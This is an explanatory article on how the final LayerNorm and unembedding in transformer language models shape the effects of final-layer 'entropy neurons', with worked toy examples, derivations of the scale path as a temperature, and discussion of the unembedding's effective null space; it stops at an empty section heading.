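# How LayerNorm shapes the effects of individual neurons in the final layers of transformer models

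## From a neuron's activation to a token probability

A transformer language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. At many points in this computation, layer normalization, or LayerNorm, rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. Engineers include it mainly because it makes training more stable. The last LayerNorm comes just before the model scores the possible next tokens. As a side effect, any component that changes the overall size of the numbers before this step changes the scores of all tokens together, even if it favours no token in particular. Some neurons in the final layer act largely through this side effect, and researchers call them entropy neurons.

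### The residual stream and the neurons that write to it

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the design of GPT-2 and most language models since. Such a model turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 768 in GPT-2 Small, the model used in much of this research. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 Small. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Its final state at a position, written $\mathbf{x}$ below, is therefore the starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs added to it.

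Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write the MLP as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{h}) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}$$

The input to an MLP layer is $\mathbf{h}$, a normalized copy of the residual stream. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps $\mathbf{h}$ to a longer list of numbers (3,072 in GPT-2 Small). The nonlinear function $\phi$ transforms each number separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to $d$ numbers. A neuron is one entry in the longer list, and its activation, $n_i$, is its value after $\phi$.

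Multiplying by $W_{\text{out}}$ adds up its columns, each weighted by one activation. So neuron $i$ contributes $n_i\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ to the residual stream, where $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$, the neuron's output weights, is the $i$-th column. That column is fixed after training, so only the activation $n_i$ depends on the text.

Many newer models, including LLaMA2 and the Qwen series, have gated MLPs, where a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, only one of which passes through $\phi$. The neuron's output is still its activation times a fixed column, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$. But GPT-2's $\phi$ never falls below about −0.17, so a GPT-2 neuron's output can be large only in the direction of $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$, while a gated neuron's output can be large in that direction or the opposite one.

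### The final normalization

After the last layer, $\mathbf{x}$ goes through one more LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x} - m(\mathbf{x})}{\sigma(\mathbf{x})} \odot \boldsymbol{\gamma} + \boldsymbol{\beta}, \qquad \sigma(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_j \left(x_j - m(\mathbf{x})\right)^2 + \epsilon}$$

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean $m(\mathbf{x})$ of the $d$ entries from each entry. It then divides by the scale $\sigma$, which is the standard deviation of the entries apart from a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. Finally, it multiplies each entry by its own learned factor in the gain $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ (an operation written $\odot$) and adds the learned bias $\boldsymbol{\beta}$.

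A residual stream with only four entries, (5, 3, 1, −1), has a mean of 2, so subtracting the mean leaves (3, 1, −1, −3). Dividing by the standard deviation, √5 or about 2.24, gives roughly (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). This vector has length 2, the square root of the number of entries. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, showed that these two steps place nearly every input with $d$ entries close to a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 27.7 for GPT-2 Small. They keep the direction of the centred vector but discard its length, so multiplying the input by ten gives practically the same result.

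Riechers also points out that the division is the only nonlinear step in the formula. Subtracting the mean is a linear projection that removes the vector's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The gain and bias make up an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant.

LLaMA2, Gemma and many other recent models have a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich introduced in 2019. It skips the subtraction and usually has no bias:

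$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}}{\sigma(\mathbf{x})} \odot \boldsymbol{\gamma}, \qquad \sigma(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_j x_j^2 + \epsilon}$$

The scale is now the root mean square of the entries. For (5, 3, 1, −1) it equals 3, and the output is about (1.67, 1, 0.33, −0.33). This vector also has length 2, but it points in a different direction from the LayerNorm result because the mean was not subtracted.

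### Logits, probabilities, loss and entropy

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so in GPT-2 it has 50,257 rows of $d$ numbers each. Multiplying it by the normalized vector gives every token a score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_t$ into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits (2, 1, 0), the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same number to all three logits multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor.

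Research on these neurons repeatedly uses two summaries of the output, cross-entropy loss and entropy. The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first token was correct and 2.41 if the third was, so a confident mistake produces a high loss. Entropy, $H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$, measures how spread out the probabilities are and does not depend on which token came next. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely (1.10 for three tokens, about 10.8 for GPT-2's full vocabulary). The example distribution has an entropy of 0.83, which would also be the average loss if the three tokens occurred at the predicted rates. Researchers in this area usually call a prediction confident when its entropy is low, though Stolfo and colleagues concede that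 entropy is a rough proxy for confidence.

### Tidying the weights

Before comparing a neuron's output weights with the rows of $W_U$, researchers usually rewrite the model's weights in an equivalent form, because different sets of weights can compute the same function and some of the differences between them are irrelevant. Stolfo and colleagues apply three such rewritings that matter at the model's output end.

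Folding merges the gain and bias into the matrix that comes next. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ stands for the centred and divided vector, then

$$W_U(\boldsymbol{\gamma} \odot \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \boldsymbol{\beta}) = \left(W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\boldsymbol{\gamma})\right)\hat{\mathbf{x}} + W_U\boldsymbol{\beta}$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(\boldsymbol{\gamma})$ is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One can call the bracket the new unembedding matrix and the last term a fixed bias on the logits. The logits themselves come out identical. The gain is easy to forget about otherwise, and it matters: a residual-stream entry with a gain near zero has almost no influence on the output, however large the corresponding numbers in the original $W_U$.

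Centring the output weights means subtracting the mean of $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ from each of its entries. If a neuron adds the same constant to every entry of the stream, the mean rises by that constant, which LayerNorm then subtracts, and the standard deviation does not change. Since every component reads the stream through a LayerNorm, this uniform part of $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ has no effect anywhere in the model. The argument fails for RMSNorm. The vectors (5, 3, 1, −1) and (3, 1, −1, −3) differ only by a constant, so LayerNorm maps both to the same output, but their root mean squares are 3 and 2.24, and RMSNorm maps them to different outputs. In an RMSNorm model, the uniform part of $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ therefore has an effect and must be kept.

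Centring the unembedding subtracts the average row of $W_U$ from every row. This lowers every logit by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*, a reference page for a widely used interpretability library, explains that centring helps because some components add something to every logit, which a researcher looking at raw logits can mistake for an effect. Centring is valid for both kinds of normalization.

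Once every component's output has a mean of zero, so does $\mathbf{x}$, and the whole route from the final residual stream to the probabilities shrinks to

$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W_U\,\mathbf{x}}{\sigma(\mathbf{x})} + \mathbf{b}\right)$$

with $W_U$ now standing for the folded and centred matrix, and $\mathbf{b}$ for the leftover bias. RMSNorm models have the same form without any centring of $\mathbf{x}$.

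Folding removes the gain and bias but leaves the division by $\sigma(\mathbf{x})$. No further rewriting can remove this division, because a matrix is fixed, while the scale $\sigma(\mathbf{x})$ depends on $\mathbf{x}$ and so changes at every position of every text. Through the scale, each neuron can affect what all the other components contribute to the logits. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, give folding as the reason one can "lightly ignore" layer normalization when building intuition, but folding does not remove this effect.

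### Why the last layer, and what ablation means

The effects of a neuron in an early layer are hard to trace. Later attention heads can copy its contribution to other positions, and later MLPs can amplify or cancel it, so a change in the output might be due more to those components than to the neuron. Only the final normalization and the unembedding lie between a neuron in the final layer's MLP and the output, which is why Stolfo and colleagues restrict their study to that layer. Such a neuron's activation at one position can affect only the prediction at that position.

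This makes interventions exact and cheap. To ablate a neuron is to replace its activation with some other value $a$ and see what changes. In the final layer the new residual stream is simply

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (a - n_i)\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$$

and one needs to recompute only the last two steps. Zero ablation sets $a = 0$. Mean ablation sets $a$ to the neuron's average activation over a dataset, which leaves its typical contribution in place and removes only the variation from text to text. Clipped ablation resets the activation to the mean only where it exceeds the mean, so it isolates what the neuron does when it fires more strongly than usual.

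Only a final-layer neuron's effect on the output is simple. Its activation depends on the entire network below it, and the equation does not describe that dependence.

### The neuron as a unit of study

A few years ago, basing an explanation on single neurons would have seemed odd. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of hopefully cleaner features.

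In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give descriptions of a model's computation as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. In October Nick Cammarata made a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. The essay presents this as a preliminary audit, and the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

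*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the token "John" in both cases, although the inputs seem unrelated. Across the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

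Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind and co-authored the entropy-neuron study, disputes the larger conclusion. As IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grows about twentyfold. An explanation that lists the neurons involved would therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron on the list were fully interpretable.

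This dispute matters less for neurons in the final layer. Researchers can read these neurons' output weights directly from the model and calculate the effect of ablating one, even if no one can name the concept it represents.

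## The two paths through the final normalization

Changing the activation of a final-layer neuron adds a vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the final residual stream. For an ablation, $\boldsymbol{\delta} = (a - n_i)\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$. This vector affects the logits in two ways: the unembedding maps it to a change in each token's logit, and it changes the scale by which LayerNorm divides the whole residual stream. We can separate these effects exactly with algebra.

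The formulas below use the tidied weights, so $\mathbf{x}$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ have mean zero, $W_U$ includes the gain, and $\mathbf{b}$ is the leftover bias. The same formulas hold for an RMSNorm model, except that $\sigma$ is the root mean square and $\mathbf{x}$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ keep their means.

### Splitting the change in the logits

Before the change, the logits are

$$\mathbf{z} = \frac{W_U\,\mathbf{x}}{\sigma} + \mathbf{b}$$

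and afterwards, with $\sigma'$ as the new scale, they are

$$\mathbf{z}' = \frac{W_U(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta})}{\sigma'} + \mathbf{b}$$

Now suppose someone adds $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ but keeps dividing by the old scale. The model never does this by itself, but a researcher can store $\sigma$ from the original run and reuse it. The frozen-scale logits are

$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{frozen}} = \frac{W_U(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta})}{\sigma} + \mathbf{b}$$

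Going from $\mathbf{z}$ to $\mathbf{z}_{\text{frozen}}$ and from there to $\mathbf{z}'$ gives

$$\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z} = \underbrace{\frac{W_U\,\boldsymbol{\delta}}{\sigma}}_{\text{direct path}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\frac{W_U(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta})}{\sigma}}_{\text{scale path}}$$

The direct path depends on how the unembedding maps the neuron's output weights, and it can favour some tokens over others. In the scale path, the same factor multiplies every component's contribution.

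This split is exact, but it depends on the order of the two changes. If the scale changed first and the neuron's contribution came second, the direct path would be $W_U\boldsymbol{\delta}/\sigma'$ and the scale path would act on $\mathbf{x}$ alone. The two versions differ only slightly when the scale barely changes. The order above is more practical because it matches the experiment of freezing the scale. Stolfo and colleagues compute the loss for each neuron with the scale frozen and with it free to change. Comparing the two gives the LayerNorm share, which measures how much of a neuron's effect runs through normalization.

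The term "direct effect" can be misleading in this literature. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, use it for the whole difference between the logits with and without a component, with the scale recomputed. By "direct" they mean that no other head or MLP comes between the component and the logits. Their measure includes both paths, while direct logit attribution, which divides a component's output by the stored scale, gives only the direct path.

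### How far a neuron can move the scale

For a centred residual stream, $\sigma^2 = |\mathbf{x}|^2/d + \epsilon$, where $d$ is the model's width. Expanding $|\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}|^2$ gives

$$\sigma'^2 = \sigma^2 + \frac{2\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta} + |\boldsymbol{\delta}|^2}{d}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ cancels in the difference. The second term in the numerator is never negative, so it can only increase the scale. The first term is positive when the neuron reinforces what is already in the residual stream and negative when it opposes it.

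It is easier to see the sizes involved by writing $r$ for the length of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ relative to $\mathbf{x}$ and $c$ for the cosine between them. With $\epsilon$ neglected,

$$\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma} = \sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}$$

A write that is orthogonal to the residual stream ($c = 0$) and 5% as long raises the scale by about 0.125%. A parallel write of the same length raises it by 5%, forty times as much.

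So a neuron that writes orthogonally to the residual stream needs large output weights, a large activation or both to change the scale much. To raise the scale by 10%, its output must be about 46% as long as the whole residual stream. This helps explain why entropy neurons have unusually large output weights.

Small departures from exact orthogonality matter, though. For the 5% write, a cosine of only 0.025 would double the increase. Random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have cosines of around 0.036, positive or negative, so for a small write the sign of the first term can easily determine whether the scale goes up or down. These effects may average out over many texts, but not if the residual stream regularly has a component along the neuron's output weights.

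A neuron can lower the scale only by cancelling existing content, which requires $c < -r/2$. The write must point against the content along its direction and be less than twice as large as that content. As the neuron writes more in such a direction, the scale falls until all the content along that direction is cancelled, then rises.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, reports neurons with opposite effects on the scale. In a model of GPT-2 Medium's size, fixing the activation of a final-layer neuron at larger values increased both the scale and the average entropy of the output. Doing the same to a neuron one layer earlier, whose output weights point almost the opposite way (cosine −0.886), lowered both. The residual stream probably usually contained a component along this shared direction, which one neuron extended and the other reduced. If the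 stream had been orthogonal to the direction, both neurons would have raised the scale, because $|\boldsymbol{\delta}|^2$ is positive whichever way a neuron writes. Some of the second neuron's effect may instead have come from the final layer's reaction to it, which the formula leaves out.

In the same paper, Gurnee and colleagues mention cases in which a higher activation of the first neuron reduced the entropy, and they suggest that the true mechanism may be more complicated. Cancellation is one possible explanation. When the residual stream points against the neuron's output weights, a higher activation lowers the scale, up to a point.

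### A model with three tokens

A model of width four is small enough to work out by hand. Vectors with four entries and a mean of zero have three independent directions, for example

$$\mathbf{e}_1 = \tfrac12(1, 1, -1, -1), \quad \mathbf{e}_2 = \tfrac12(1, -1, 1, -1), \quad \mathbf{e}_3 = \tfrac12(1, -1, -1, 1)$$

These are orthogonal and have length one. Let the vocabulary be the tokens A, B and C, with unembedding rows $2\mathbf{e}_1$, $2\mathbf{e}_2$ and $\mathbf{0}$, and the bias be zero. A component along $\mathbf{e}_3$ then has no direct effect on any logit.

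When $\mathbf{x} = 4\mathbf{e}_1 + 2\mathbf{e}_2 = (3, 1, -1, -3)$, its squared length is 20, so the scale is $\sqrt{20/4} = \sqrt5$, or about 2.24. The logits are $8/\sqrt5$, $4/\sqrt5$ and 0, or about 3.58, 1.79 and 0. They give probabilities of 0.84, 0.14 and 0.02 and an entropy of 0.51 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms).

Now a neuron adds $6\mathbf{e}_3$, so the residual stream becomes (6, −2, −4, 0). The products of the unembedding rows with the stream are still 8, 4 and 0, so the direct path is exactly zero. But the squared length rises from 20 to 56, and the scale from 2.24 to $\sqrt{14}$, about 3.74, so the logits fall to 2.14, 1.07 and 0. The probabilities become 0.68, 0.23 and 0.08, and the entropy rises to 0.80 nats.

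The table compares this write with two others.

| Vector added | New scale | Probabilities of A, B, C with the scale frozen | Actual probabilities | Actual entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.51 |
| $6\mathbf{e}_3$ | 3.74 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.68, 0.23, 0.08 | 0.80 |
| $\mathbf{e}_2 + 6\mathbf{e}_3$ | 3.91 | 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.07 | 0.88 |
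| $2\mathbf{e}_1 + \mathbf{e}_2$ | 3.35 | 0.93, 0.06, 0.00 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.51 |

The neuron that adds $\mathbf{e}_2 + 6\mathbf{e}_3$ uses both paths. Its direct path raises B's logit by 0.89, and its scale path lowers it by 1.15, so B's logit falls overall. B's probability still rises, because the logit of its main competitor, A, falls much further. Looking only at B's logit would therefore give the wrong sign for the neuron's effect on B's probability.

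The last row is a write parallel to $\mathbf{x}$ and half its length. It does not change the model's output, but with the scale frozen, it would seem to make the model much more confident.

### The scale as a temperature

Users of language models can often set a temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities out. When the bias is zero, the scale path acts like a temperature of $\sigma'/\sigma$, because $\mathbf{z}'$ is the frozen-scale result multiplied by $\sigma/\sigma'$. Apart from its direct path, a neuron that raises the scale by 10% has the same effect as setting the temperature to 1.1. In the three-token model, the scale path of adding $6\mathbf{e}_3$ is equivalent to a temperature of 1.67.

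Write $\beta$ for the inverse temperature, so that the probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(\beta\mathbf{z})$, and let $Z = \sum_t e^{\beta z_t}$. Since $\ln p_t = \beta z_t - \ln Z$, the entropy is

$$H = \ln Z - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[z]$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}[z]$ weights each token's logit by its current probability. The derivative of $\ln Z$ with respect to $\beta$ is $\mathbb{E}[z]$, and the derivative of $\mathbb{E}[z]$ is the variance of the logits under the same weighting. Two terms cancel, which leaves

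$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) includes this among its results about temperature. Because a variance cannot be negative, a larger scale (a smaller $\beta$) never reduces the entropy, and it leaves the entropy unchanged only if all logits are equal.

The variance also determines how much a change in the scale affects the entropy at a given position in a text. If one token has nearly all the probability, or if the prediction is nearly uniform, the weighted variance is close to zero and a small change in the scale barely changes the entropy. In the three-token model the variance starts at 0.64, so a 1% increase in the scale adds about 0.006 nats of entropy. A neuron can therefore have quite different effects on the output at two positions, even if it has the same activation and causes the same relative change in scale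 at both.

Mattei and Loureiro show that the highest probability falls as the temperature rises, and that a broad class of other measures of spread behave like entropy. They also describe a geometric property, versions of which go back to at least 1978. Suppose the model's original prediction has a single most likely token and gives every token some probability. Then, among all distributions with a given entropy, the closest to the original is always the original at a different temperature. Closeness here is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In that sense, the scale path is the least disruptive way to change how spread out a prediction is.

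The effect on the loss depends on which token comes next. For a correct token $y$, the loss is $\ln Z - \beta z_y$, and its derivative with respect to $\beta$ is $\mathbb{E}[z] - z_y$. A small drop in the scale therefore increases the loss when the correct token's logit is above the weighted average and decreases it when the logit is below. After the neuron adds $6\mathbf{e}_3$, the loss rises from 0.18 to 0.38 if the correct token is A, but falls from 1.97 to 1.45 if it is B and from 3.76 to 2.52 if it is C.

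The effects above are on the prediction at one position. A neuron that raises the entropy of each prediction does not necessarily make generated text more varied. Mattei and Loureiro give a toy model of two-token texts in which a higher temperature at both steps can reduce the entropy over whole texts. The first token is one of two almost equally likely options, and the slightly likelier one has a very uncertain continuation while the other has a nearly certain one. Lowering the temperature makes the likelier option more common, and over some range this adds more uncertainty than the lower temperature removes. Raising the temperature over that range has the opposite effect.

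### What the bias does to the argument

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change their order. With a zero bias, the scale path therefore never changes the tokens' ranking, and any reordering must come from the direct path. The same is true when the bias is equal for all tokens, because adding a constant to every logit does not change the softmax output.

Other biases can break the rule, because the model adds $\mathbf{b}$ after the division. Suppose the residual stream contributes 1 to token A's logit and 0 to token B's, while the bias contributes 0 to A's and 0.8 to B's. A leads by 1 to 0.8. If the scale goes up by a third, the residual stream's contribution to A shrinks to 0.75 and B takes the lead, although the direct path is zero. Mattei and Loureiro prove more generally that a linear rescaling of the logits plus a constant vector keeps the top token for every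 possible set of logits only if the vector has the same value for every token.

The entropy result needs a correction too. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the part of the logits that the scale divides, so that the probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(\beta\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{b})$. Repeating the derivation gives

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(u) - \mathrm{Cov}(u, b)$$

with the variance and covariance again weighted by the current probabilities. If tokens with a high $u$ tend to have a low $b$, the covariance is negative, and if it is negative enough, a larger scale lowers the entropy. And as the scale grows without limit, the output does not approach a uniform distribution. It approaches $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{b})$.

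Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* that this bias favours common words in GPT-2. In GPT-2 Small, its rank correlation with token frequency in the training corpus is 0.78. They then averaged each model's predictions over 5,000 sequences, with and without the bias, and compared the averages with the corpus frequencies. Removing the bias increased the KL divergence between the two from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 Small. The increase was smaller in GPT-2 Medium, to 0.34, and slight in Large and XL, to 0.17.

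So in GPT-2 Small, where entropy neurons have been studied most, the comparison with temperature is only approximate, because a neuron that raises the scale also gives more relative weight to a bias towards frequent words. The comparison should be closer in the two largest GPT-2 models, and it is exact in models such as LLaMA2 whose final RMSNorm has no bias.

### The geometry, and why a parallel write does nothing

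The parallel write in the table raised the scale by half and left the output untouched. The geometry of normalization explains why.

With $\epsilon$ left out, normalization rescales the centred residual stream to length $\sqrt{d}$ and keeps only its direction, so many inputs share one output. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) shows that LayerNorm maps a plane of inputs containing the all-ones direction to two opposite points, except for the line where the centred vector is zero.

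Riechers keeps $\epsilon$ in the formula and finds that outputs lie slightly inside the sphere, at a distance from the centre of

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1 + d\epsilon/|\mathbf{x}|^2}}$$

for a centred input $\mathbf{x}$. With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.00001 and a residual stream whose entries have a variance of one, the shortfall is about five parts in a million.

The normalized vector lies on a sphere, so its squared length is fixed, and any increase in one direction's share reduces the total share of the others. In the three-token model, the squared length is 4. Before the neuron fires, $\mathbf{e}_1$ contributes 3.2 and $\mathbf{e}_2$ contributes 0.8. After the neuron adds $6\mathbf{e}_3$, $\mathbf{e}_3$ contributes 2.57, which leaves only 1.43 for the two directions that affect the logits.

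For small changes, the same geometry appears in the Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in the input into the resulting change in the output. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, derive it in order to study why gradients vanish in some transformer designs. Without the gain and $\epsilon$, it is

$$J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - \frac{1}{d}\hat{\mathbf{x}}\hat{\mathbf{x}}^\top\right)$$

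where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is the all-ones vector and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the centred and divided residual stream. They prove that the bracket is an orthogonal projection. It removes any component along $\mathbf{1}$ and any component along $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and keeps everything else as it was, which in GPT-2 Small means 766 of 768 dimensions. The RMSNorm version, which appears in *Chaos in reason* (2026), removes only the component along $\mathbf{x}$.

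Applied to a neuron's centred write, the Jacobian gives the first-order change in the logits:

$$\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}W_U\left(\boldsymbol{\delta} - \frac{\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}}{d}\,\hat{\mathbf{x}}\right)$$

The first term in the bracket is the direct path and the second is the scale path. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is parallel to $\mathbf{x}$, the two cancel. Large changes cancel too, because adding $r\mathbf{x}$ multiplies both the residual stream and its scale by $1 + r$, and the factor drops out for any $r$ above −1. If the definition includes $\epsilon$, as in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), the cancellation is incomplete, and normalization multiplies a small parallel change by $\epsilon/\sigma^2$ times the usual $1/\sigma$, instead of by zero.

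A write can therefore change the scale without changing the output. A parallel write raises the scale most efficiently, but it also multiplies the logits' numerators by exactly the factor that the normalization divides out. An orthogonal write avoids this cancellation, but it makes the second term zero, so it changes the scale only at second order, through $|\boldsymbol{\delta}|^2$.

A third possibility is that part of $\mathbf{x}$ lies in directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing, its effective null space. A neuron that writes along this part has practically no direct path, but it still changes the scale to first order because $\mathbf{x}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is not zero. In the three-token model, adding $\mathbf{e}_3$ to the original residual stream raises the scale by 2.5%. If the stream already contains $6\mathbf{e}_3$, the same write raises the scale by 11%, because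 it adds to a component that is already there.

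## Directions the unembedding barely reads

In the three-token model, $\mathbf{e}_3$ had no direct effect on the logits because no unembedding row had a component along it. Researchers use the singular value decomposition (SVD) to check whether a trained model's unembedding also has such directions.

### Sorting directions by their effect on the logits

Imagine every possible write of length one to the residual stream. Some change the logits a lot and others only a little, where the size of a change is the length of the vector of logit changes. The SVD finds the direction with the largest effect, then the direction with the largest effect among those orthogonal to it, and so on until it has $d$ orthogonal directions. These are the singular vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$, and the size of each one's effect is its singular value $s_i$:

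$$W_U = \sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i\,\mathbf{q}_i\mathbf{v}_i^\top, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_d \ge 0$$

Each $\mathbf{q}_i$ is a unit vector with one entry per token. With the scale frozen at $\sigma$, a write of length $\ell$ along $\mathbf{v}_i$ changes the logits by $(\ell s_i/\sigma)\,\mathbf{q}_i$, so $\mathbf{q}_i$ determines which logits go up, which go down, and in what proportion.

For the three-token model with a centred unembedding, the largest singular value is 2 and belongs to $(\mathbf{e}_1 - \mathbf{e}_2)/\sqrt2$. A write along this direction raises A's logit and lowers B's equally. The direction $(\mathbf{e}_1 + \mathbf{e}_2)/\sqrt2$ has the next largest singular value, 1.15, and a write along it raises the logits of A and B relative to C's. The singular value of $\mathbf{e}_3$ is zero.

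In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) notes that $s_i^2$ is the sum of the squared components along $\mathbf{v}_i$ of all the matrix's rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. When the matrix is centred, a small singular value therefore means that the rows of most tokens hardly differ along that direction. The sum weights all tokens equally, however rarely the model predicts them.

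### Exact and effective null spaces

The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it maps to exactly zero. A matrix that maps many dimensions to few always has a large null space, but GPT-2 Small's unembedding maps 768 dimensions to 50,257, so it can keep every direction distinct. A matrix of this shape with independent random entries of variance one has singular values between about 196 and 252, so its weakest direction has almost four fifths of the effect of its strongest. The shape of the unembedding therefore gives no reason to expect an exact null space or anything close to one.

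LayerNorm creates one trivial exception, the all-ones direction, which the mean subtraction removes. Xu excludes this direction before computing the SVD, leaving 2,047 directions in Pythia-1B, which has width 2,048. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so models that use it keep all their directions.

An effective null space consists of directions whose singular values are tiny but not zero. Stolfo and colleagues found one in the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small. The matrix's 768 sorted singular values drop sharply to near zero around index 755, and they took the bottom 12 directions as the effective null space. The output weights of the entropy neurons they selected lie almost entirely within it.

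*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a security paper, describes an attack that works out a model's width from its outputs alone. The attack was nearly perfect on the models tested, but for GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768. The final hidden activations over 10,000 queries showed the same shortfall when the model ran at its default numerical precision. At a higher precision, all 768 dimensions were in use, but about a dozen singular values were far below the rest. Coarse arithmetic was enough to hide these directions, which illustrates what "effective" means in practice. This result supports the finding about the weights only indirectly, because it measures activations.

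The gain can also produce tiny singular values. In the two Qwen3 models that Xu examined, the gain is close to zero for a few entries of the residual stream. The folded unembedding has two near-zero singular values in the 8B model and three in the 1.7B model. The token rows may still have ordinary values in those entries before the gain is folded in.

### Dropout as a possible cause

Training leaves GPT-2 Small with a dozen dimensions that hardly help to distinguish tokens, which is odd. Stolfo and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which sets a random selection of entries to zero at each training step. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether the residual stream had dropout during training. The unembedding of the version with dropout had generally lower singular values, with the widest gap among roughly the 10 smallest.

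Stolfo and colleagues hypothesize that dropout encourages redundancy. If any entry of the residual stream may be set to zero, a model does better when it stores the same information in several places. The unembedding would then combine overlapping copies and use fewer independent directions. A null space requires linear dependence among the columns of $W_U$, which occurs when all the rows lie in, or very near, a subspace of fewer than 768 dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues instead describe linear dependence among the rows, which is always present because $W_U$ has about 50,000 rows of 768 numbers each.

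The comparison is decent evidence that dropout shrinks the lowest singular values, although it covers only one pair of small models. It does not test the redundancy explanation. Stolfo and colleagues also infer that entropy neurons should be more common in models trained with dropout. This is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing the neurons themselves.

### Rho and its chance level

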